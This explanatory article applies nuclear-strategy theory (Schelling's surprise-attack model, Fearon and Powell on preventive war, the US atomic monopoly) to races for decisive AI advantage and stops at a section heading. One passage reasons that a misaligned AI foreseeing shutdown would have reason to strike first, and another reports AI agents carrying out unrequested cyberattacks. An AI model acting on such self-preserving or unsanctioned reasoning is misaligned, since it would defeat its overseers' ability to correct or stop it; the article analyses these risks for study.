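# Short windows of decisive AI advantage, analysed with nuclear strategy

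## What is a transient window of advantage?

A transient window of advantage is a limited period in which one actor holds a capability that could settle a conflict in its favour, before rivals catch up or rules restrain it. The best-known case is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which began with the first test in New Mexico in July 1945 and ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union surprised Washington by testing its own bomb. For four years the United States could threaten Soviet cities without fear of a nuclear reply, but it did not attack them. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived interest in the subject because a state, a company or perhaps an AI system could gain a lead that is large, brief and subject to few rules.

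A window opens when one side gains a new capability, such as a weapon, a way of finding previously hidden targets, or a defence good enough to blunt the other side's missiles. Rivals can close it by building or stealing the same capability, or by finding a countermeasure. A treaty or law can also close it by banning the capability or its use. Rivals can catch up quickly. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear device nine months later and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955.

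A transient advantage is dangerous because the actor holding it has to consider using it before it expires, whereas a lasting advantage would let it wait. The actor's rivals also know when the advantage will expire, so they have to consider whether to act first.

The value of a lead depends on lead time and conversion time. Lead time is how long the nearest rival needs to match the leader's present capability. Conversion time is how long the leader needs to turn a technical lead into a result that rivals cannot undo. If a rival is seven months behind and conversion would take two years, the leader probably gets little more than a head start. If the rival is two years behind and conversion would take seven months, the leader has seventeen months to spare. This calculation assumes that the lead stays the same size, but if AI speeds up its own development, the leader may pull further ahead every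 month.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. Whether AI could give anyone such a lead is disputed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take the possibility seriously but note the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything, so conversion time may be long however capable the AI is.

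### Who could hold one

A state is the familiar holder of such an advantage. It has armed forces and intelligence services to exploit a lead, and other states watch it for signs that it will. The scenario that worries Rendall and colleagues begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. AGI might then help design its successors, in a self-reinforcing cycle that researchers call an intelligence explosion. This could quickly produce superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Some of the writers they cite think that whoever got there first could take over the world.

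A company could also hold such an advantage. Companies train the leading models, so a new capability normally exists on a company's servers before any government has it. A company could use its lead to break into rivals' systems or buy political influence, but it is far more likely to use it to capture a market. Unlike a state, a company may have its closest rival in the same city, and its own government can regulate it or requisition its work. It is much less clear that a company could impose its will on states than that a state with the same technology could.

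An AI system would be an unusual holder of such an advantage. It would need goals that differ from its developers' and enough ability to act on them, but it wouldn't need to be conscious, as Rendall and colleagues point out. People can retrain such a system or switch it off while it is weak, but they probably can't once it reaches superintelligence. They would therefore have reason to act early, and the system, if it could foresee a shutdown, would have reason to act first. Rendall and colleagues describe this as a security dilemma, in which each side's attempt to make itself safe threatens the other. They think both might be tempted to strike first even if both would rather cooperate.

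### Opportunity and vulnerability

A window of opportunity is a limited period in which one side could gain by acting. A window of vulnerability is the same period for the side that a rival could attack or overtake. The years from 1945 to 1949 were a window of opportunity for the United States and therefore a window of vulnerability for the Soviet Union.

The leader often has a motive to attack, particularly when it expects its lead to shrink. But a follower that sees the leader pulling away may decide that its own chances will never be better, and that sabotaging the leader now is safer than having to submit to it later. One current proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), tries to make this motive useful. Under MAIM, states would deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

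The leader could offer a bargain instead, promising to treat everyone decently after it has won, but by then nothing would hold it to the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a side that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its later strength. A follower may prefer to fight now rather than accept a good offer it cannot enforce.

A window of advantage can also be imagined. In the late 1950s the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union, but many Americans believed it was behind, first in bombers and then in missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed missile gap. A government that wrongly believes it is vulnerable can still build weapons, make threats or attack as if the danger were real.

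### Striking first

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's forces before the opponent can use them. In nuclear planning, the targets are missile silos, bomber airfields, submarine bases, weapon stores and command posts. In the early 1950s, American bombers were concentrated at a few crowded airfields, and a surprise raid on them would have been a clear example of a first strike. The time available for a response then shrank. Bombers took hours to reach their targets, but the intercontinental missiles of the 1960s took about thirty minutes, and missiles fired from nearby countries or from submarines often took less than ten.

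Second-strike capability is the ability to survive a first strike and retaliate. The standard example is a missile submarine hidden at sea. An attacker who cannot find the submarine must expect retaliation, even if the rest of the attack succeeds.

An attack by the side that strikes first can be preemptive or preventive, depending on the attacker's reason. A side attacks preemptively when it believes the other is about to attack. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egypt in June 1967. Egyptian troops had massed in Sinai, Israeli leaders thought war was imminent, and the Israeli air force destroyed most of Egypt's aircraft on the ground. Historians still argue over whether Egypt was about to attack, but the definition depends on what the attacker believes. A side attacks preventively when it expects the balance of power to worsen and prefers to fight now. The American invasion of Iraq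 in 2003 is an example. The case for war rested on what Iraq might do with weapons it could acquire in future, and hardly anyone argued that an Iraqi attack was days away.

Governments have a motive to blur the line between preemption and prevention, since preemption is much easier to justify under international law. The 2002 US national security strategy used the term "preemption" for a policy that extended well into prevention. According to *Hitting First* (2020), a study of preventive attack strategies, some critics saw this policy as a reckless break with established doctrine, while defenders saw it as a timely update of the long-standing right of self-defence. For the study of windows, the main difference is timescale, since states preempt when they fear an imminent attack and act preventively when they fear decline over years. Researchers can then use formal models to work out how large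 each fear must be before an attack is worthwhile.

### Two kinds of stability

Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when war looks likely. The economist Thomas Schelling, who did most to shape the idea, included perceived gains as well as real ones. The crowded airfields of the 1950s made crises less stable. President Eisenhower reasoned that commanders could recall bombers already in the air, whereas bombers left on the ground might never take off. Launching them early is a sensible precaution for one side, but when both sides decide to do it in the same week, each thinks the other is preparing to attack.

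Arms race stability holds when neither side has an incentive to build more weapons out of fear that the other could profit from striking first. James Acton, a specialist in nuclear policy, treats crisis stability and arms race stability as the same concern on different timescales. Deciding to preempt takes minutes to days, raising the alert level takes hours to days, moving weapons to new bases takes months or years, and enlarging the arsenal takes years.

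Either problem can occur without the other. Two states with well-hidden submarines may stay calm in a crisis and still add warheads for decades, as the superpowers did. If they instead have small bomber forces on open runways, they may feel no urge to build more, yet come under pressure to strike first when a dispute turns serious. Both problems are possible with AI. Developers and governments can race for years without a crisis, and a single report that a rival's system has begun to improve itself could leave them only days to decide how to respond.

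### AI in December 2026

American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead in AI, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. The research group Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its capability index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch AI also estimates that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about four months. More recently, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took 93 days to reach a level previously associated with a closed American model, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), though it remains 11 or 12 points behind the top closed models on a separate index. The leading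 companies have begun to talk about pacing, or deliberately slowing the rate at which models improve. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave two reasons for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mostly because AI now helps to build the next AI. The second was that, over the same summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in what became known as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. Within a day the heads of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with the call, according to Connor Martin in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

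### What restraint covers

Restraint is anything that stops the holder of an advantage from using it, or from increasing it faster than anyone can check. Technical safeguards can make a model refuse to help with a biological weapon, or keep a model under test off the internet. Law can compel developers to assess risks and let a government block a dangerous system. Agreements bind actors who are under no common authority, but so far they are limited. For example, the United States has taken steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

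An actor may also hold back. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic has set itself a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can work on improving the next one, and has delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Martin doubts how far such voluntary restraint can go. He describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down alone without some assurance that the other won't exploit it.

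A lead can therefore be used for caution as well as attack. A developer two years ahead can spend a year on testing and still be first. People disagree about how much caution the present lead allows. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, that the American lead over China is much shorter than that, and that an international deal is therefore probably unavoidable. If Lifland is right, a short window is dangerous even if the leading developer has no wish to attack anyone.

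### Why nuclear strategy, and where the comparison strains

Analysts turn to nuclear strategy because nuclear strategists have studied sudden, temporary and possibly decisive advantages for longer than anyone in other fields. As early as 1946, Bernard Brodie thought the bomb was most effective against cities, while William Borden expected the enemy's nuclear forces to be the first target. Most of the vocabulary above comes from such debates. Analysts can also test the theories against eighty years of history, including crises in which leaders believed a window was open and had to decide what to do.

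In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles, hints at what a state might risk to stop a rival gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They add that the superpowers needed decades to develop their imperfect procedures for managing nuclear risk, and that nobody has equivalents for AI more capable than people.

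The analogy is weakest where the technologies differ, and three differences matter throughout.

AI strength is harder to measure than a count of missile silos, which satellites can photograph, because a model's strength depends on the task. When British and American government institutes tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, for cyberattack ability in July 2026, its overall score was 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). That gap is wide, given that Chinese models usually look a few months behind on general measures. One of the benchmarks gives the model a known software flaw and measures whether it can build a complete working attack from it (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A general staff might care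 only about that score. Rendall and colleagues warn that different parties will reach different conclusions about the balance of power, so two sides could go to war with each expecting to win.

Companies build AI, whereas governments built the bomb, so "the American lead" means the leads of a few businesses that compete hardest with each other. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. A Cold War president could order a halt to weapons production, but a president who wanted to halt AI development today would have to deal with firms that have shareholders and customers. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing in September to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars.

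Finally, others can copy or steal AI. Soviet spies obtained designs from the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still needed years to produce the plutonium. A trained model is a set of files, so a thief with enough chips could run it almost at once. A competitor can also learn from a model without stealing its files, by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether distillation and talent can make up for a large disadvantage in computing power. It reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Some analysts conclude that espionage would make any AI advantage fleeting. That would lower the value of a lead, but it would also leave a holder already inclined to act with less time to do so.

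## When does it pay to strike first?

A government has reason to attack when it expects to get more by fighting now than by waiting. If it is considering preemption, it has to judge how likely the other side is to attack and how much it would lose by letting the other side go first. The case for prevention depends on how much weaker the government will be later and what terms it will then have to accept. Either kind of threat can give it reason to go to war even when both sides would prefer peace.

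### Schelling's model of preemption

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. He wrote the paper for RAND, a defence think tank, and it is better known as a chapter of his 1960 book, *The Strategy of Conflict*. His example is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and so on. If shooting first is an advantage, each has a reason to shoot in self-defence, and that reason is stronger because the other has it too.

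Schelling first tried to model each side's fear of attack as an endless series of probabilities: the chance that the other side wants to attack, the chance that it thinks we want to attack, the chance that it thinks we think it does, and so on. He dropped the idea because the terms are not connected, so a player would have to guess each one separately. Instead he gave each side a single number, P, the chance that it will attack even though it should not. P covers a leader who is irrational, a leader who secretly prefers war, and an accident that sends off the bombers. Schelling assumed that both sides know both numbers, which still left open his main question of whether a small known risk grows once each side allows for the other's fear.

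The payoffs are simple:

- If both sides hold back, each gets 1.
- If one side attacks alone, it gets h and its victim gets −h.
- If both attack at once, each gets 0.

Schelling set h below 1, so even a successful surprise attack is worth less than peace, and fear is the only reason to attack.

Suppose the other side intends to hold back but has a chance P of attacking anyway. A side that attacks gets h if the other does hold back and nothing if both attack, which is worth (1 − P)h on average. A side that waits gets 1 if the other holds back and −h if the other attacks, which is worth (1 − P) − Ph. Waiting is therefore better as long as

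1 − P − Ph > h − Ph

The term Ph cancels, which leaves

P < 1 − h

Comparing two mistakes gives the same limit. Attacking an opponent who would have held back loses 1 − h, the difference between peace and a won war. Waiting when the opponent then attacks loses h. As a first strike becomes more valuable, the first loss shrinks and the second grows.

A side's own chance of attacking by mistake does not affect its choice between restraint and attack. If waiting is better than attacking, then so is restraint, which means waiting most of the time and attacking by mistake some of the time. The chance of a mistake does affect the payoffs, so the table below allows for errors on both sides. Schelling used h = 0.5, and the row with h = 0.9 applies his formula to a larger first-strike advantage.

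| h | P for each side | Value of restraint if the other side intends restraint | Value of attack if the other side intends restraint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.40 | Both hold back |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.10 | Both attack |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.72 | Both attack |

With h at 0.5, each side can tolerate any risk below 50 per cent that the other will attack by mistake. With h at 0.9, the limit falls to 10 per cent. A 20 per cent risk, which was tolerable before, now makes both sides attack, although neither has become more hostile or careless. More accurate missiles could raise h in this way, as could better information about where the other side keeps its forces. Second-strike capability keeps h small, so each side can tolerate a high risk of a mistaken attack by the other.

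### Why rational fear tips over

Schelling found that the two sides' fear of each other adds nothing to the danger until the chance of error passes a limit, after which war is certain. He had expected a multiplier, in which each side's fear added a little to the other's until a small risk became a large one. With h at 0.5, two sides that each have a 49 per cent chance of attacking by mistake both choose restraint, but at 51 per cent both attack for certain. Errors alone still make 49 per cent dangerous, since the chance that neither side attacks by mistake is only about one in four.

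One unreliable side can be enough to make both sides attack. Schelling gave one player a 0.8 chance of error and the other 0.2, again with h at 0.5. The steadier player would get −0.14 from restraint and 0.10 from attack, so it attacks in self-defence. The erratic player would prefer mutual restraint, which is worth 0.46 to it, against 0.40 for attacking. But it can work out that the steadier player will attack, so it attacks too.

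He also let the players move in turn, over many rounds, to imitate the chain of "he thinks that I think". The chances of error add up over the rounds, but the result is the same. Either whoever has the first turn attacks at once, or nobody ever chooses to attack. This is because a rational player in this model has only two options and picks the better one, so a little more fear affects the choice only if it changes which option is better.

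The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), doubts that this form of the problem is dangerous at all. If each side would attack only because it expected the other to, he argues, they have a coordination problem, and two governments that both prefer peace should be able to solve it by talking. Schelling partly agreed, noting that players who could check each other's understanding could agree not to shoot and would have no reason to cheat. Such an agreement depends on both players knowing the true values of P, which is hard in the middle of a crisis.

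### How fear can grow by degrees

Fear compounds only if a player's chance of attacking rises gradually with its fear, as it does in nervous players. If the householder's hand shakes more when the burglar looks frightened, and the burglar's shakes more when the householder does, each makes the other more likely to shoot. Schelling left the equations general, but a made-up example shows how they work. Suppose each side has a 2 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, plus half of whatever chance it sees in the other. The two chances settle at 4 per cent. If each side adds nine-tenths of the other's chance instead, they settle at 20 per cent, and if each adds all of it, they never settle. With h at 0.9, 20 per cent is twice what a calculating leader would tolerate, so nervous crews could push calm governments over the limit.

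Nervousness is physiological, though, and Schelling wanted to know whether reasoning alone could produce the same effect. He found two ways it could. One is through a rational committee whose members have different thresholds for attacking. As the danger rises, more of them favour attack, and if chance partly determines who attends that day, the probability of a majority for war gradually rises too.

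Schelling's other example is an imperfect warning system. Operators can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for an attacking plane and start a war. With a given system, they can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will require less evidence before it responds, which raises the chance that a false alarm will lead it to attack. The other government notices and lowers its standard as well, which gives the first another reason to lower its own. The chance of war climbs even though both act rationally at every step. Whether it levels off depends on how strongly each reacts to the other. Schelling also noticed that an opponent on higher alert is harder to surprise, so attacking it by mistake would have worse consequences, which may make a government more careful about false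 alarms.

Both sides end up with warning systems that are too sensitive, because each protects itself from surprise while leaving the other to bear part of the added risk of accidental attack. Schelling calculated that if the two sides are equally likely to attack deliberately and must have identical systems, they would do best with no warning system at all. Neither then expects a net gain from surprise, so only the chance that nobody attacks matters. The conclusion fails if winning a war is worth more than peace, because some warning is then needed to keep a surprise attack from being worthwhile. It is also weaker with more than two powers, since a government watching for a third country's bombers will not want to make its warning system less sensitive.

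Such an agreement would in any case be hard to enforce. An inspector can count radars but can't see how long a commander would wait to be sure a warning was real, and a breach might be discovered only after it had started a war. Schelling therefore preferred to change the equipment. Both sides could spend more on making their warning systems reliable, and the richer side might pay to improve its opponent's system. He added that some technical improvements would make things worse because they would lead both sides to accept more false alarms.

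### Giving up the ability to surprise

A side can also gain by making its own surprise attack less effective. Schelling gives an example in which h is 0.5, a steady player has a 0.2 chance of error and an erratic player has a 0.6 chance. The steady player would get 0.12 from mutual restraint and 0.20 from attacking a player that meant to hold back, so it attacks. The erratic player expects this and attacks too, so both get 0.

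Now suppose that the steady player can no longer take anyone by surprise, perhaps because its bombers are slow and easy to see. Restraint is now worth only 0.08 to it, less than before, because an accidental attack of its own would no longer catch the other side unprepared. But attacking would bring it nothing, so it holds back. The erratic player can work this out, holds back too, and gets 0.56. Both are better off, including the steady player, which lost the ability to surprise. Giving up surprise helps only in a middle range, here when the erratic player's chance of error is between one half and two-thirds. Below that range the steady player would have held back anyway, and above it the steady player attacks even without surprise, because waiting has become too dangerous.

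The other side has to be able to see the sacrifice, or it will keep expecting an attack. Schelling compared the two sides to business partners who don't quite trust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business.

### When surprise is worth more than peace

All of this assumes that each side prefers peace to a successful surprise attack. Fearon considers the harder case of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings often help people cooperate, but they don't help here because the victim of the first betrayal is dead and can't punish it.

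In his version, war follows when attacking first, instead of being attacked, raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as shares of what they are fighting over. If a state wins 60 per cent of the time when it attacks and 40 per cent when it defends, no settlement is safe once the combined costs fall below a fifth of the stake. The shares that the two sides would need in order not to attack then add up to more than the whole stake.

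This holds only for one meaning of "offensive advantage". If attacking just takes fewer resources than defending, Fearon finds that the two sides have less room for a settlement but will keep one if they reach it. If new weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely, war becomes riskier, and states that care most about survival may become more cautious. He also doubts that governments often face the extreme case, in which one side or the other would attack whatever the diplomats agreed. Even in July 1914, when European leaders exaggerated the advantage of striking first, he finds none who reasoned this way. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages reduce the room for compromise and make a dispute more vulnerable to bluffing and misjudgement.

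### Prevention and the commitment problem

Preventive war raises a puzzle that can be easy to miss in cases of preemption. War destroys things, so two governments that agreed on the likely result could divide the stake accordingly without fighting and share what they saved. Fearon gives two reasons why rational governments may still fail to do this. They may have private information about their strength or determination and a motive to lie about it. Or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain that both prefer to war, which is called a commitment problem.

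A rising state's offer of generous terms is therefore worth little to its declining rival, even if the rising state means it at the time. War can follow without either state lying or misreading the balance of power.

A small calculation shows when the declining state will prefer to fight. Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in every period, such as the yearly revenue of a province. The declining state would win a war today with probability p, but from the next period on its chance of winning will be p − Δ. The winner takes the whole stake permanently. War reduces the declining state's payoff by d in every period from then on. The discount factor, δ, measures patience. If δ is 0.9, a benefit next period counts for nine-tenths of the same benefit today, and an income of 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10, in total.

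Fighting now is worth (p − d)/(1 − δ). If the declining state waits, the most the rising state can give it this period is the whole stake, worth 1. From the next period on, the rising state will press its demands until its rival is only just willing to accept them instead of fighting, and the declining state then gets what a war would bring it with its reduced chances. It therefore attacks now if

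(p − d)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ(p − Δ − d)/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δΔ/(1 − δ) > 1 − p + d

The left side is the present value of all the winning chances the declining state will lose. The right side is what it loses this period by fighting, since it gives up a certain 1 for a chance p of winning 1 and also loses d. Later losses from war cancel out because the declining state bears them either way. It bears them directly if it fights, and if it waits, the rising state knows how much the declining state wants to avoid war and imposes terms that are worse by that amount.

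With even odds (p = 0.5), δ at 0.9 and a war cost of 0.1 per period, the declining state attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than about 0.07, so a drop from 50 per cent to 43 per cent is enough. If war costs 5 per period, the formula gives a threshold of 0.61, but a state with even odds has only 0.5 to lose, so no drop would be enough. The formula applies only while a later war would still be worth something to the declining state, because a rival cannot take more from it than everything. With the same odds and the same δ, attacking is never worthwhile once war costs 0.4 per period, because holding the whole stake in peace for a single period is then worth as much as fighting. This is a reason to expect preventive motives to be weak when war would be nuclear, and stronger when a side can use a low-cost method such as sabotage.

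Patience makes preventive attack more attractive, because a patient state cares more about the long future in which it will be weak. With the war cost at 0.1, a state whose δ is 0.8 attacks only if it expects a loss of more than 0.15, while for a state whose δ is 0.99, an expected loss of less than 0.01 is enough. The speed of the decline also matters, because Δ is the loss in one period. If the same loss of 0.07 is spread evenly over ten periods, each step is far too small to justify a war, and the rising state can keep the peace by making concessions in each period.

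### How far the condition depends on the model

The inequality above is a rewritten form of Fearon's. He counts the losses from war as one lump sum, so a loss of 0.1 per period becomes a single loss of 1 when δ is 0.9.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a more general condition: bargaining breaks down when the shift in power between periods exceeds the bargaining surplus. The surplus is the whole stake minus what the two sides could secure by fighting, so it equals what a war would destroy. If the stake is worth 10, the odds are even and war destroys a tenth of the stake, each side can secure 4.5 by fighting and the surplus is 1. The declining side fights if the rising side's fighting value in the next period, discounted by one period, exceeds its current value by more than 1. This requires the rising side's probability of winning to increase by about 0.18, more than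 twice the earlier figure.

The difference comes mainly from who makes the offers. In Powell's model the declining side makes them, so in later periods it keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting. In Fearon's model the rising side makes them and keeps the savings. As the two sides become more patient (δ approaches 1), both thresholds fall, Fearon's towards zero and Powell's to 0.11, the point at which the gain from fighting now no longer covers what the war destroys. Large and sudden shifts are dangerous in both models, but a figure such as 0.07 depends on who will have the stronger position in later bargaining, and a declining government can hardly know that in advance.

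Fearon concludes, contrary to the usual picture of preventive war, that the declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept", and need not expect its rival to attack it later. Better information would not help, because the two sides in the model already agree about their relative strength, and that agreement is part of the problem. The rising state might benefit from giving away some of its new strength. This is how Fearon explains the old European custom of compensation, in which a state that had gained territory let its neighbours gain some too.

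Concessions can also create the problem they are meant to solve. If a state hands over a province that contains a mountain pass, it will be weaker in the next negotiation. Powell reports that small concessions with small effects don't lead to war in such a model, because the two sides can keep adjusting. But if a concession shifts the balance of power abruptly, the state may do better to fight than to concede. He applies similar reasoning to objects that two sides can't divide. They could draw lots, with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the damage of fighting, but the loser would have no reason to honour the draw.

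Powell adds two motives that don't require any shift of power between states. A faction in government may choose war because victory would help it stay in office, even when the country as a whole would do better to settle. A state may also attack because deterrence costs too much to maintain indefinitely. This thought troubled President Eisenhower in 1953 when he considered the cost of holding off the Soviet Union.

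### Preemption and prevention compared

The first-strike problem resembles the preventive-war problem. Powell points out that a state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift of power in the opponent's favour. If war destroys a tenth of the stake and both sides are patient, bargaining fails once a state's chance of winning is about 11 percentage points higher if it attacks first than if it is attacked. The same threshold applies to preventive war. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) read Powell as showing that the two mechanisms are strategically equivalent.

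Fear of a surprise attack and fear of decline need different remedies. In Schelling's model, a hotline or a visible stand-down can help, because both sides want to hold back and need only to be sure that the other will too. Talking does much less for a declining state that already understands its rival perfectly. Hidden submarines make it safer to wait out a crisis, but they address decline only if they also guarantee the state a tolerable position later. Delay helps a government that fears an imminent attack, but a government that fears decline is worse off with every quiet year and may come to see a calm period as its last good chance to strike.

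The two remedies can also conflict. A declining state that gives up its ability to launch a surprise attack, as Schelling recommends, makes a crisis safer but may weaken its position in later bargaining. If it keeps that ability in order to slow its decline, its rival still has a reason to strike first.

### When nobody knows how large the shift will be

So far the declining side has known exactly how much it would lose, but real governments have to guess. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) models states that may or may not acquire a new weapon in any given period. The decision to attack then depends on the expected shift in power, so a large but unlikely loss can weigh the same as a smaller, more certain one. In the earlier example, the declining side attacks if its expected loss is above 0.07. Suppose for simplicity that a rival's weapons programme either succeeds next year, cutting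 the declining side's chance of winning by 0.35, or never succeeds. If success has a 10 per cent chance, the expected loss is 0.035 and the state waits. At 25 per cent, the expected loss is nearly 0.09 and the state attacks.

If the guess is wrong, a state may attack to stop a weapon that would never have worked, or do nothing while a rival gets one far sooner than expected. Bas and Coe find that war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, probable and lasting. They also find that fear of a future war can cause one now. This doesn't happen in Fearon's model, but it can in theirs because either side may get the new weapon, so power can move back and forth.

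A government can also watch its rival's programme before deciding whether to strike. A later paper, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016), models one state investing in nuclear weapons while another observes its progress imperfectly. If the two reach no deal, the observer waits and attacks only when the weapon seems imminent. Waiting makes sense because an early attack brings all the harm of war to stop a weapon that may never be built. But the programme may succeed before the observer notices, or the observer may attack over progress that wasn't real.

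Whether a rival can see the investment matters even more. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) shows that if one state can see perfectly whether another is investing in a weapon that would shift the balance of power, peace prevails, because the threat of preventive war deters the investment. If the investment can stay hidden, a state may be tempted to finish the weapon in secret and reveal it only once it is built. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists, even if the state has built nothing but cannot prove it. This risk is serious for AI, because outsiders find its strength hard to measure.

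More certainty is not always safer, however. In *Are You Certain?*, Schub argues that confidence promotes peace when the evidence supports it, but that leaders and their advisers often overestimate how precise their information is. He expects this mistake to be most common when a government makes its estimate without its diplomats, or when its leader has never been in combat. The threshold for preventive attack can be a matter of a few percentage points, so a falsely precise estimate may be worse than admitting ignorance.

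### Do leaders calculate like this?

One objection to these models is that real leaders don't reason this way. The economist Alexander Field goes further in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn’t Occur* (2014). He argues that game theory, applied strictly to players who care only about themselves, predicted a nuclear war. John von Neumann, one of the founders of the theory, drew that conclusion and favoured attacking the Soviet Union at once. On this logic, if there was some chance of destroying the enemy's forces or its will to retaliate, striking was better whatever the enemy did. Many American officials agreed with him, but they repeatedly lost the argument over more than a decade. Field concludes that deterrence worked because people were not rational and self-regarding in the theorists' sense. He points out that people in laboratory experiments also often cooperate when the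 theory predicts they won't.

The objection proves less than Field suggests. Von Neumann's conclusion requires that a first strike have some chance of success and that success be better than peace, as it is for the gunslingers. If an attacker would expect to lose even a few cities in return, peace may well be better, and selfish players can then hold back for selfish reasons, as they do in Schelling's model. Field's argument about retaliation is stronger. A leader whose country has already been destroyed gains nothing by destroying another, so the fear that keeps h low depends on a threat that a coldly rational leader might not carry out.

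Schelling defended the assumption that players are rational because it lets analysts reason step by step. He allowed that the results might turn out to be a good approximation of real behaviour or a caricature of it. He also thought that analysts could not work out the principles of successful play by deduction alone and would have to study how people behave.

Fearon replies that irrational leaders and bad domestic politics surely do cause wars, but that nobody can tell how much they matter without first knowing what rational leaders would do. For example, a rational leader who meets unexpected firmness in a crisis should wonder whether the opponent is militarily stronger than he had thought. Fearon knows of no clear case in which a leader did so, although leaders often revise their views of an opponent's resolve. This suggests to him that disagreements about military strength may come more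 often from people's limited ability to handle complicated estimates than from secrecy. He also thinks German fears of Russia's growth, a motive for preventive war, probably did not cause the war in 1914 by themselves, but did make Berlin much more willing to risk one.

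## How often have states attacked through a window?

Governments have attacked through some of the windows that historians can identify, but they have passed up most of them. The exact count depends on what qualifies as a preventive war. The American atomic monopoly is the best-documented case of restraint, because the US government has declassified much of what officials said about attacking while it lasted.

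### The American monopoly, 1945–49

General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote early in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the atomic plants of any country that was not a firm ally before they became a threat. Winston Churchill, then out of office, wanted a showdown with the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. The Truman administration sought international control of atomic energy through the Baruch Plan of 1946. When that failed, it kept its monopoly and did not attack.

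The United States had fewer atomic bombs than almost anyone outside the government knew. The stockpile held nine in the middle of 1946, thirteen a year later and fifty in the middle of 1948. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found, in *The Origins of Overkill*, that the military had assembled none of the fifty, that putting one together took 39 men more than two days, and that only about thirty bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of officers told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that it expected an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities to kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The committee did not expect the attack to defeat the Soviet Union or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

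The United States therefore had a lead of several years but no quick way to turn it into victory. It also overestimated how long the lead would last. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviets would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, but they tested one the following month. By June 1950, when the monopoly had ended, the Americans had nearly three hundred bombs and more than 260 aircraft to deliver them. The monopoly had not made Stalin especially cautious either, since he blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and kept the blockade up for nearly a year.

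### The years of superiority

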